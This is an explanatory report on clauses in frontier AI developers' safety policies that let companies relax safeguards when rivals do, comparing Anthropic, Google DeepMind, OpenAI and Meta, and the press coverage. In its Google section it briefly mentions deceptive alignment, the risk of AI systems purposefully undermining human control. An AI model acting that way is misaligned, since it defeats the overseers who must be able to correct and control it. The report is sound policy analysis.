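# Clauses that let AI developers relax safeguards when rivals do: what the press noticed and how policymakers responded

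## Safety policies and the clauses that depend on rivals

A frontier safety policy states which dangerous capabilities a developer of the most capable AI models tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Each of these developers has at some point made its safeguards depend on what other developers do, in a passage known as a competitor-conditional clause. Google DeepMind published such a condition in February 2025, OpenAI added a similar one that April, and Anthropic built its February 2026 policy around the same reasoning.

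The policies began as voluntary documents. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's comparison of the policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists twelve publishers as of December 2025: the three named above plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists thirteen because it includes Shanghai AI Lab.

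A company could rewrite its safety policy at any time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways that outside observers read as a weakening, no external body could object or demand a justification. The European Union and California have since attached legal duties to these policies.

### From a test to a decision

OpenAI's rules on biological weapons show how a policy is supposed to work from start to finish.

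The developer first tests the model. Biologists may write questions about making dangerous pathogens, and the developer compares the model's answers with those of experts. The developer may instead run an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a task with the model's help and researchers measure how much it improves their performance.

The developer then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. OpenAI calls the relevant threshold "High". A model reaches it if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what that person could have done with 2021 tools. OpenAI has judged that models such as deep research, its system for long research tasks, were close to that threshold before it added any safeguards.

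Once a model crosses the threshold, it must have safeguards to keep people from misusing or stealing it and to keep it from causing harm on its own. OpenAI identifies the plausible ways harm could occur, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure whether each safeguard works well enough. Typical safeguards are training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its outputs, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

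The last step is deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI promises not to deploy a "High" model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Developers do not always follow these steps in order. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that called for them. Not every policy contains every step, either. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting a deployment in nine, though the two groups differ slightly.

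The whole sequence also depends on the company's own judgement, which is unusual for a dangerous technology. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear power, where a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. Those limits apply to harm itself, and an aircraft maker cannot choose its own. AI developers write their own capability thresholds, which use what a model can do as a stand-in for harm, so they are free to make the rules depend on what their rivals do.

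### Why a promise might depend on rivals

One reason for these clauses is commercial. Safeguards take money and time, and a company that delays a release to build them can lose sales to one that does not. Williams and colleagues note that no company gives this reason in its policy, so it remains an inference, though an easy one to make. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) comes close to stating it when it says that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum is an industry body whose members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have an obvious interest in flexibility. Strong safeguards can also help a company commercially, because a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company that already has such safeguards will spend less on complying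 with later regulation.

The other reason, which companies state openly, is that one careful company cannot ensure safety by itself, because it cannot remove a danger that another has released. If a freely available model already helps novices make a pathogen, OpenAI's refusal to help them protects few people. Anthropic took the argument further in 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning about what would happen if one developer paused alone: the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer carry out their research on safety.

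Economists have begun to quantify what happens when one AI developer slows down alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing laboratories that share the risk of a catastrophe. With illustrative inputs, the laboratories pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months when they race, compared with 69 months under a rule that binds all of them. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. This supports the intuition that restraint by one company achieves less than restraint by all. However, the laboratories in the model choose only how fast to do research and keep their safety effort fixed, so the model does not measure what happens when a company drops a safeguard.

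The safety argument also fits some dangers better than others. It fits poisoning better than bad medical advice, because a would-be poisoner refused by one model can switch to a laxer one. The harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people using chatbots that give it, so a second careless company adds to the harm however careless the first one was.

A developer that rejects both reasons can make a unilateral commitment, which it says it will keep whatever its rivals do. Many readers thought Anthropic's early policies were commitments of this kind. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the 2026 version, disagrees in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that Anthropic had always included a warning that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, though he grants that the policy easily gave the other impression. The distinction between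 firm and conditional promises was therefore unclear well before the clauses of 2025.

### Baseline risk and marginal risk

The safety argument depends on marginal risk, which is the risk of severe harm that one developer's model adds to the baseline. Baseline risk is what already exists because of other developers' models and other tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this idea to models whose weights anyone can download: such a model adds very little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

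Developers have a decent reason to compare a new model with something that already exists. This is easier than estimating the total risk, which nobody can do with much confidence because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances.

It is hard to choose a baseline for measuring the risk a model adds, because the same model can appear to add much more risk against one baseline than another. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1 percent in a world of textbooks and search engines. Developer A releases a capable model without safeguards, and the chance rises to 1.5 percent. Developer B then finishes an equally capable model and considers releasing it without safeguards too, which would raise the chance to 1.55 percent. B's model adds about half a percentage point of risk, as A's did, if the baseline is textbooks and search engines,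 but only 0.05 points if the baseline is the world after A's release.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which one they used. It warns that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while total risk rises to an unacceptable level. Developers also use other baselines, including human performance and their own previous model.

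A developer can use a fixed baseline and a moving one in the same policy. OpenAI's "High" threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, but its April 2025 clause lets the company consider a rival's later release when deciding how strong the safeguards must be. The Frontier Model Forum described a similar combination in the policy Anthropic had in mid-2025, with a fixed 2023 baseline for judging the model without safeguards and a provision for reconsidering the safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. Under either policy, a developer can release a model that counts as dangerous against the fixed baseline with weaker safeguards because of a rival's actions.

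Other industries do compare new products with existing ones. European transport regulation, for instance, sets a minimum by requiring that a new system be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Four kinds of condition

In October 2025 Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen published policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Dependence on rivals can enter a policy in four ways:

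- A developer may lower its safeguards after a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, as OpenAI's clause allows.
- A developer makes its adoption of safeguards depend on whether the whole field adopts them, as Google DeepMind did in February 2025.
- A developer sets its thresholds to count only what a model adds to existing tools, as Meta did in 2025.
- A developer promises to do no more than match its competitors, or to hold back only while it is ahead of them, an approach that shaped Anthropic's 2026 policy.

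Thresholds like Meta's are the easiest to overlook because the developer never has to relax any safeguards. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enables the scenario, Meta's model does not cross the critical threshold, and the safeguards attached to that threshold never apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Meta's defence that a capability alone does not show that a model will enable harm, and that a developer should not hold back useful models on that ground. Microsoft and Amazon also measure a model against existing tools. Amazon's wording might cover competitors' models but does not say so explicitly, so the count of six includes both explicit permissions and interpretations.

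Before Anthropic adopted the idea of matching competitors, the Frontier Model Forum suggested in June 2025 that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the industry's current baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards to allow comparison. Anthropic's version separates what the company will do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic does not commit to carrying out those recommendations alone. Under one passage, Anthropic will delay development if a highly capable model makes this necessary, but only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, still has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

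### What to ask of a news article

Readers who rely on the companies' own announcements will miss many changes to these policies. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) examined 392 substantive changes for which the developer had published some account, such as a changelog or a blog post. On a strict count, a reader could not have identified 252 of them (64 percent) from that account alone. On a lenient count, which gives credit for naming the general class of commitment, the figure was 118 (30 percent). These shares are approximate because language models did much of the coding and no second person repeated it independently. OpenAI's changelog did mention its clause, so reporters could have learned of it there.

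An article about a new safety policy can mention the clause in the headline, mention it only in the body, or leave it out, even when it covers the policy at length. PC Gamer's headline about Anthropic's policy change gave competitors' conduct as the reason, so even people who read only the headline would have seen that point.

An article that omits the clause's limiting conditions misdescribes the clause, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a company that may relax its safeguards only after a public announcement has given itself less freedom than one that may do so quietly.

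An article about one company's clause can mislead readers if it doesn't compare the clause with those of other companies. Someone who read only about OpenAI in April 2025 could easily have concluded that it was the first major developer to adopt such a clause, but Google DeepMind had published its own condition in February.

An article that mentions a clause shows that a journalist noticed it. Whether the journalist described it correctly and whether anyone with public authority acted on it are separate questions. A regulator can act on safety policies in general without considering the clauses, and a widely read story can lead to no official response.

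"No coverage found" means that a search returned nothing, not that nobody wrote about the clause. Coverage can be behind a paywall, deleted from a website, broadcast only on air, or published in newsletters and languages that search engines index badly. Finding nothing in the complete archive of one large newspaper is good evidence that the newspaper didn't cover the clause, but much weaker evidence about the press as a whole.

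## The first conditions, at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its safeguards because of another developer's conduct. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own conditions in 2025. The early texts differ most in what a rival has to do before the company may relax its safeguards, and in what obligations the company then has to governments and the public.

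### Anthropic's emergency clause

Anthropic (2023) based its first policy on AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level specifies the safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. It promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards.

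Anthropic put the exception in its rules for changing the policy. In an "extreme emergency", it wrote, "we could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent unless somebody intervened. AI also had to be useful for defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case to the public as far as possible.

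A commercial competitor would rarely fit this description. A rival's chatbot that gave novices real help with a pathogen would be dangerous, but Anthropic could not stop it by removing Claude's filters, so the emergency clause would give the company no reason to remove them. The clause rests on self-defence, because a defender might need a powerful model sooner than its own safeguards would allow.

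Anthropic rejected the argument from marginal risk in the same document. In a footnote, it wrote that a model might move from level 3 back to level 2 if society's defences against biological or cyber attacks improved, or if dangerous information became easier to find. But Anthropic would not count the effects of other companies' language models, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It wrote that other models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

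### The footnote of October 2024

Thirteen months later, Anthropic accepted the argument it had rejected. In footnote 18 of version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, it considered the case where another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger itself, and wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

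The other developer in this scenario need not be malicious or have finished the dangerous model. Anthropic did not explain how it would find out that a competitor was about to cross a threshold, or how it would judge safeguards that the competitor had not published.

Under the footnote, Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. The 2023 clause would have had it consult governments before loosening anything, whereas the footnote let it lower its safeguards first and lobby afterwards. Still, it would be embarrassing for a company to admit that the whole industry, itself included, is exposing the world to serious risk, and having to do so would probably make it think harder before using its exception.

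Anthropic attached the footnote to its rule on policy changes, which requires the board to approve each change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, and the company to publish the new text before it takes effect. This placement suggests that lowering the safeguards would count as a policy change, in which case Anthropic could not do it secretly. However, the company set no minimum level for its safeguards.

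Readers could easily miss the footnote. Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 describes eleven "most notable" changes, and the footnote is not among them. The changelog does repeat the company's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, includes the same commitment without mentioning rivals. But the Frontier Model Forum described a provision about other developers in Anthropic's mid-2025 policy, so the footnote, or something close to it, was probably still there.

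Holden Karnofsky has said that Anthropic always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The 2024 footnote supports his statement. The 2023 emergency clause supports it much less, because a rival's failure to keep similar commitments is far less extreme than a rogue state being about to cause a catastrophe, and the footnote about other companies' models counts against it. Anthropic added an appendix about competitors only in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

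### Google DeepMind's sentence of February 2025

The main text of the first Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind (2024) published that May, does not make the company's safeguards depend on anyone else's. The framework introduced Critical Capability Levels, Google's name for capability thresholds, and early tests to show when a model was getting close to one. If a model got that close before its safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add further protocols so that no model crossed a threshold without safeguards.

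Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on February 4, 2025. In the introduction, Google called the safety of frontier AI a global public good and said that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole field applies them. It asked readers to treat these safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

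The sentence starts with "certain mitigations" and ends with "the protocols described in this Framework", a much larger category. The protocols include testing models for dangerous abilities, and the public-good argument gives no reason to think testing is less useful when rivals skip it. Google may have meant only the expensive safeguards, but read literally, the sentence made the whole framework conditional.

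Google DeepMind also left out nearly everything that would let an outsider tell whether the condition had taken effect:

- It named no trigger. A reader cannot tell how many organisations have to adopt similar protocols, how similar these must be, or by what date.
- It accepted no duty to announce that it was holding back a safeguard because others had not adopted it.
- It set no floor, meaning a minimum that it would keep whatever its rivals did.

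Google's closest thing to a disclosure duty is a separate passage on models that pose an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. In that case, Google aims to share information with government authorities where this would help the development of safe AI. A model that lacked a safeguard because rivals lacked it might qualify, but Google promised only to "aim" to share, and only with governments. Anthropic's footnote, published four months earlier, was more specific about when it applied and what Anthropic would then have to do, although it too set no minimum level of safeguards.

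Another difference is that Anthropic described safeguards that it would have in place and might later lower, while Google described safeguards that it might never adopt. If Google held back, it would not visibly break a promise, so journalists would have less to report. Google also weakened its language on pausing in the same version. In 2024 it had written that it "would" put a model on hold, but it now wrote that a response plan "may involve" doing so.

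There is a decent case for conditions of this type. If every developer would accept expensive safeguards provided the others did, a company's public offer to do the same can help them reach agreement, and it costs the company less than adopting the safeguards first. But the offer works only if others know what would satisfy it. A competitor that read Google's sentence in February 2025 would not have known how to meet Google's condition.

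### Where Google's argument fits

Google's reasoning is strongest for protecting model weights from theft. The framework uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which level 2 should stop most opportunistic professionals and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions. For a model that could fully automate AI research, Google DeepMind recommended level 4 but stressed that the field as a whole must adopt it. A thief needs only one copy, so if three companies hold equally capable models and one guards its weights badly, the thief will target that company, and the other two companies' security will protect society very little.

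Google acknowledged that exceptional security may have "substantial innovation costs". Safety and commercial arguments therefore supported the same choice, and an outsider could not tell which had decided it.

The argument works less well for deceptive alignment, Google's term for the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. Google DeepMind wrote that dealing with this risk requires safeguards on every AI system with critical capabilities. Removing the risk completely would require that, but a second system out of control adds danger even when one already exists, so Google's safeguards on its own models would be worth having whatever its competitors did.

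Version 2.0 also included a narrower provision that let Google adjust its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than other widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". This is a sensible use of evidence about competitors, because if comparable models have circulated for a while without severe harm, the original worry may have been exaggerated.

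### How the condition moved in September 2025

Google removed the "may depend on" sentence seven months later. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on September 22, says instead that certain safeguards work best when the whole industry adopts them, and that Google's adoption would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted them too. The new passage describes what the safeguards can achieve and no longer makes Google's conduct conditional. Google also stopped describing the safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole.

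Google moved its reference to rivals from the introduction to the criteria it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Someone who compared only the introductions would wrongly conclude that Google had dropped its condition.

Google DeepMind measures a model's added danger against a world without generative AI, so a model that gives real help with biological weapons would reach its threshold even if a competitor had already released an equally capable one with weak filters. Staff would have to develop safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk far enough, and a governance body would have to approve it before release. Google DeepMind lists five factors that the safety case could take into account, including what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are similarly capable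 and have few safeguards, the company reasons, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". The governance body could therefore approve weaker filters than it would have required if Google DeepMind had released its model first.

Google's fuller example of this factor is a competing model with less effective safeguards than Google's own. This suggests that Google expects to stay somewhat stricter than that competitor. But a minimum set relative to a competitor falls whenever the competitor's safeguards weaken, so it offers little protection if safeguards are weakening across the industry.

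Google DeepMind would accept security for model weights below its own recommended level if, for example, it equalled or exceeded what others applied to models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. Google did not say which models it would use for the comparison, and the choice matters when one developer guards its weights well and another has published them.

Google also changed its example of a reason to adjust the recommended security levels. In February, the example was that comparable models had caused no demonstrable severe harm. In September, it was that comparable models had "weaker security applied". Unlike the February reason, the September one can apply without evidence that the danger is smaller than Google feared.

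Google's criteria are narrower for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. They take into account rivals' security but not their other safeguards. This fits the risk reasonably well, since much of the danger comes from how Google uses such a model internally, and a competitor's poor filters do not reduce that danger.

On balance, the move made the condition more usable. The February sentence covered the whole framework but was too vague to apply to any particular decision. The September wording covers less but has something closer to a trigger, a public model with equal capabilities and weaker protection. Google staff can invoke it each time a model crosses a misuse threshold. Neither version requires Google to tell anyone that a rival's weaker safeguards influenced a release.

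### April 2026: the same wording, applied more widely

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, keeps the September wording on rivals almost unchanged. It adds Tracked Capability Levels, a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse, Google now considers competitors' safeguards at this lower level as well. This did not loosen an earlier rule, because Google previously had no formal process for harms of that size.

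Other changes were stricter. Google raised the recommended security for dangerous misuse capabilities to a new "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, though the exception for models with less secure counterparts still applies. Under version 3.0, a model that had crossed a threshold was acceptable "if, for example," it met the listed criteria, which left room for other justifications. Google deleted "for example" in version 3.1.

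Google DeepMind lists six changes in version 3.1, and none concerns rivals. The exception now applies to the lower thresholds too, but a reader would have to compare the criteria line by line to see that.

### Meta's uniqueness test

Meta published its framework in the same week as Google's version 2.0. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reproduces the framework's three risk thresholds. If a model would "uniquely enable" at least one of Meta's catastrophic threat scenarios and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the proposed deployment, the model is at the critical threshold and Meta stops development. If a model gives significant help towards a scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out, it is at the high threshold and Meta does not release it. Models below that are at the moderate threshold, where the safeguards depend on test results and the release strategy.

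In one of Meta's scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skills become able to carry out complex biological and chemical work. If a competitor's model already makes this possible, an equally capable Meta model stays below the critical threshold. This happens automatically, whereas under Anthropic's footnote people at the company would have had to decide to lower a safeguard.

Meta's framework does not clearly classify a model that enables a scenario which another model also enables. Read literally, the high threshold covers models that do not enable any scenario, and the critical threshold covers models that uniquely enable one, so this model fits neither. Meta would presumably treat it as high risk and not release it. But a forum post, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, points out that Meta measures how much a model helps relative to what already exists, so a competitor's release could lower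 that figure as well.

The same post describes another way around the rule. Meta stops development only if it cannot mitigate the risk in the "proposed deployment context", so it could continue by proposing a narrower deployment, or by pointing to drastic safeguards that would make the model safe but much less useful. The post's overall reading is milder. It takes Meta to be mostly saying that it will not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and that it will protect such a model decently if it offers one through its own servers.

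Even if a model crosses the critical threshold, Meta would first pause development and investigate. According to METR's excerpts, it would try to reduce the risk and then check whether other obstacles would still prevent an attacker from causing a catastrophe. If it found some, it would add new threat scenarios to the framework and assess the model again. Development would stay on hold until Meta had adequate safeguards only if it found no such obstacles. Meta also promises to protect such a model from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". That phrase does not mention competitors, but competition strongly affects what a company can afford.

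The uniqueness test is especially awkward for models whose weights anyone can download. A competitor's model may have the same dangerous knowledge but run with filters, on servers where the competitor can block users or withdraw the model. If Meta counted that model as proof that its own was not unique, it could publish weights that nobody could recall.

### Other companies

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the most widely available comparison, does not show which other policies contain such conditions. It compares the policies on nine elements, and dependence on rivals is not one of them. The omission is understandable, because METR set out to describe what the policies share.

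The excerpts themselves show several ways of referring to other developers without relaxing anything because of them:

- Magic, which develops AI for programming, may raise its thresholds if public evidence shows that more capable models can spread freely without significant catastrophic risk. Its board has to approve the change, with input from outside security and safety advisers.
- G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, presumes that a model is below a threshold if it does worse on relevant tests than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below it. The outside model saves G42 some testing but has no effect on the safeguards that a dangerous model would need.
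- Microsoft's executives consider whether a model's "marginal benefits" outweigh the remaining risk. If competitors already offer the same benefits, this would make the case for release weaker.
- xAI requires its models to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test before it deploys them. That number stays the same whatever anyone else releases.

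Magic's provision resembles the one in Google's version 2.0, since both apply when there is evidence that a feared danger has not appeared. None of the four provisions lets a company relax because a rival has been careless, but they don't show whether other parts of the policies do. GovAI's researchers looked specifically for references to competitors and found them, explicit or implicit, in at least six of thirteen policies. Openly allowing a developer to do less because others do less was therefore a minority position in 2025, but two of the three best-known developers of safety policies had adopted a version of it before OpenAI did.

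### Who noticed Google's condition

Online commentators quoted the February 2025 sentence in full within the week and asked whether a policy with such a disclaimer could count as keeping the promises that companies had made at Seoul. They also welcomed Google's point that safety requires everyone to take part, and judged the new version an improvement overall. Google changed its principles on AI and weapons at the same time, which was a much easier story for a general newspaper than a clause in a technical document.

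The September wording was harder to find because Google had placed it among its detailed criteria. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quoted those criteria in December 2025 but shortened them. The excerpt includes half of the condition, the provision on matching others' security, but ends just before the other half, which concerns other developers' models.

Google issued a press release for each earlier version of its framework but not for version 3.1, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI staff member. The review is detailed and mostly favourable. It does not mention the role of competitors, partly because it concentrates on what was new, and the wording on rivals dated from September. Its main criticism is that Google still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability, and that the new governance section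 does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who at Google decides how much a competitor's weak safeguards should count.

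## What OpenAI's April 2025 clause says and permits

OpenAI published its clause on April 15, 2025, ten weeks after Google DeepMind published its own. The clause is section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a short passage headed "Marginal risk", and it restricts the company more than Anthropic's footnote or Google's sentence did. But its restrictions do not apply to section 4.2, where OpenAI also takes rivals into account when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

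### What a rival has to do first

The clause applies when another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. The capability must be in one of the three areas OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

Because OpenAI wrote "develop or release", a rival's model can trigger the clause even if nobody outside the company can use it. This makes some sense for self-improvement, because a developer can use such a model dangerously without releasing it. But it makes little sense for biological weapons, because someone trying to make one can't switch to an unreleased model, and OpenAI's safeguards would still protect people.

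OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" that the scenario has occurred. This would be very hard for an unreleased model without the rival's help, and Williams and colleagues explain why it is hard even for a released one. OpenAI first has to establish that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, but the rival's public claims may be exaggerated or rest on tests that OpenAI does not use. It then has to establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker, even though developers keep some safeguards secret and a model's answers do not reveal everything its developer did before release. Overestimating the rival's capabilities or underestimating its safeguards would give OpenAI a reason to relax its own.

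Williams and colleagues found that the companies do not explain in their policies how they would make these judgements, but noted that companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, which could help.

### What OpenAI may then do

Once it has confirmed the scenario, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in that capability area. A rival's careless cyber model would therefore give it no reason to relax its biological safeguards. OpenAI avoided the word "lower", but the conditions would be pointless if it only meant to raise them. It may make the adjustment only if:

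- it assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Suppose a rival releases a model that gives novices real help with a pathogen, protected only by refusal training that users can easily get around. OpenAI has an equally capable model with better refusal training, monitoring of conversations and identity checks. Under the clause, OpenAI could announce that it was dropping the identity checks, provided it judged that this added no meaningful risk. It could not drop all its safeguards, because the clause requires it to stay stricter than the rival.

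The third condition gives OpenAI a minimum that Anthropic and Google had not set for themselves. But that minimum is very low if the rival has published its model's weights with no protection, since almost any filter would then be stricter. In that case, only the first condition would restrain OpenAI, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

The first condition also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A change that made smaller attacks more likely would satisfy the condition if it didn't affect the chance of a very large one.

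The clause also does not require the rival's model to be as capable as OpenAI's. A rival's model that barely reaches the High threshold could trigger the clause for an OpenAI model far above it, and the stronger model might still be more dangerous even with somewhat stricter safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warns that a company could easily use a competitor as an excuse when that competitor is well behind. He proposes that OpenAI's model should be no more capable than the rival's, that its safeguards should include all of the rival's and more, and that a trusted third party should check both conditions. This would also stop two companies from each claiming that the other was reckless.

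OpenAI's ordinary rule is to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. On the most worrying reading of the clause, OpenAI could relax even this halt if a rival had a Critical model without such safeguards. One could argue for that reading because OpenAI lists the halt among its safeguard guidelines. OpenAI probably didn't intend it, since it wrote that such models call for "extreme caution" and that it expected to update the framework before it had one. Still, section 4.3 contains no exception for the halt.

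### What OpenAI left undefined

The clause looks precise, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had followed it:

- OpenAI did not say who confirms that a rival has crossed a threshold. In the change log, it refers to a system "we would assess as having High or Critical capability", so it probably meant its own staff.
- It gave no measure of "comparable" safeguards. One developer may remove dangerous material from the training data while another monitors conversations, and it is often unclear which protects people better.
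- It gave no number for a "meaningful" increase in risk. If a second unprotected model would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1.5 to 1.55 percent, OpenAI could argue either way.
- It did not say what the public acknowledgement must contain, how soon it must appear, or who would receive the supporting information.
- It set no date or event for restoring the safeguards. Since OpenAI promised to "keep" its safeguards stricter than the rival's, it would presumably have to tighten them if the rival did. But it made no provision for a rival that withdraws the dangerous model altogether.

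Even so, two critics of the framework liked the duty to disclose. thezvi thinks it gives good incentives, because OpenAI would draw attention to another company's irresponsible conduct. He wants OpenAI to name that company and explain what it did. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the section good on the whole, though its author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. He adds that the section may give OpenAI a less damaging way to admit that its protections are too weak, if that happens. This would help, since a company with no permitted way to fall short has more reason to hide it when it does.

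### The announcement and the change log

OpenAI described the clause differently in the accompanying blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where the trigger is that another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The post does not mention that an unreleased model is enough, or that "high-risk" stands for two defined thresholds in three areas. It also omits the promise to share information showing that OpenAI's safeguards are stricter, and the restriction to one capability area.

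The post is firmer than the framework on timing. OpenAI wrote in the post that it "would first" confirm the change in the risk landscape, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and assess the effect on risk, which suggests that the public would hear about an adjustment before it took effect. The framework requires an acknowledgement but does not specify that it must come before the adjustment.

The framework's change log is less informative than the blog post. OpenAI mentions the clause in item 11 of 12, which begins "Clarify our focus on marginal risk" and describes an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another actor releases a dangerous system. This wording hides the clause's main effect, which is that the safeguards might become weaker. thezvi also warns readers not to rely on the change log because it is incomplete. A reporter who read only the change log could easily have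 missed the story, although the blog post contained enough information to write it. The same update also offered easier stories. The headline of Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, was about OpenAI no longer treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

### Who decides

OpenAI gives no special procedure for section 4.3, so its ordinary one presumably applies. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The CEO, or a person the CEO designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

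The advisory group has little independence. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The CEO could therefore invoke the clause even if the advisory group had found the rival's safeguards adequate, and only the board could stop the CEO. AI Lab Watch doubts that the advisory group, the committee or the board would object successfully.

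In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified the passages on these powers by how strongly each pushes a decision-maker towards an action, from "allow" (weakest) to "demand" (strongest). They concluded that the framework allows the CEO to deploy dangerous models, "especially if other developers do so".

The first part of that conclusion is well founded whatever rivals do, because the CEO can always overrule the advisory group. The part about other developers is less convincing. Section 4.3 gives the CEO no power to overrule anyone, and it attaches conditions to one reason for relaxing safeguards. Coggins and colleagues quote those conditions in an endnote, but in another they write that the framework "encourages" greater tolerance of danger when a rival acts first. "Allows" would be more accurate, since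 OpenAI wrote only that it "could" adjust. They also found that the framework requires nothing of the company, partly because it is only a PDF file, but by that standard no voluntary policy could require anything.

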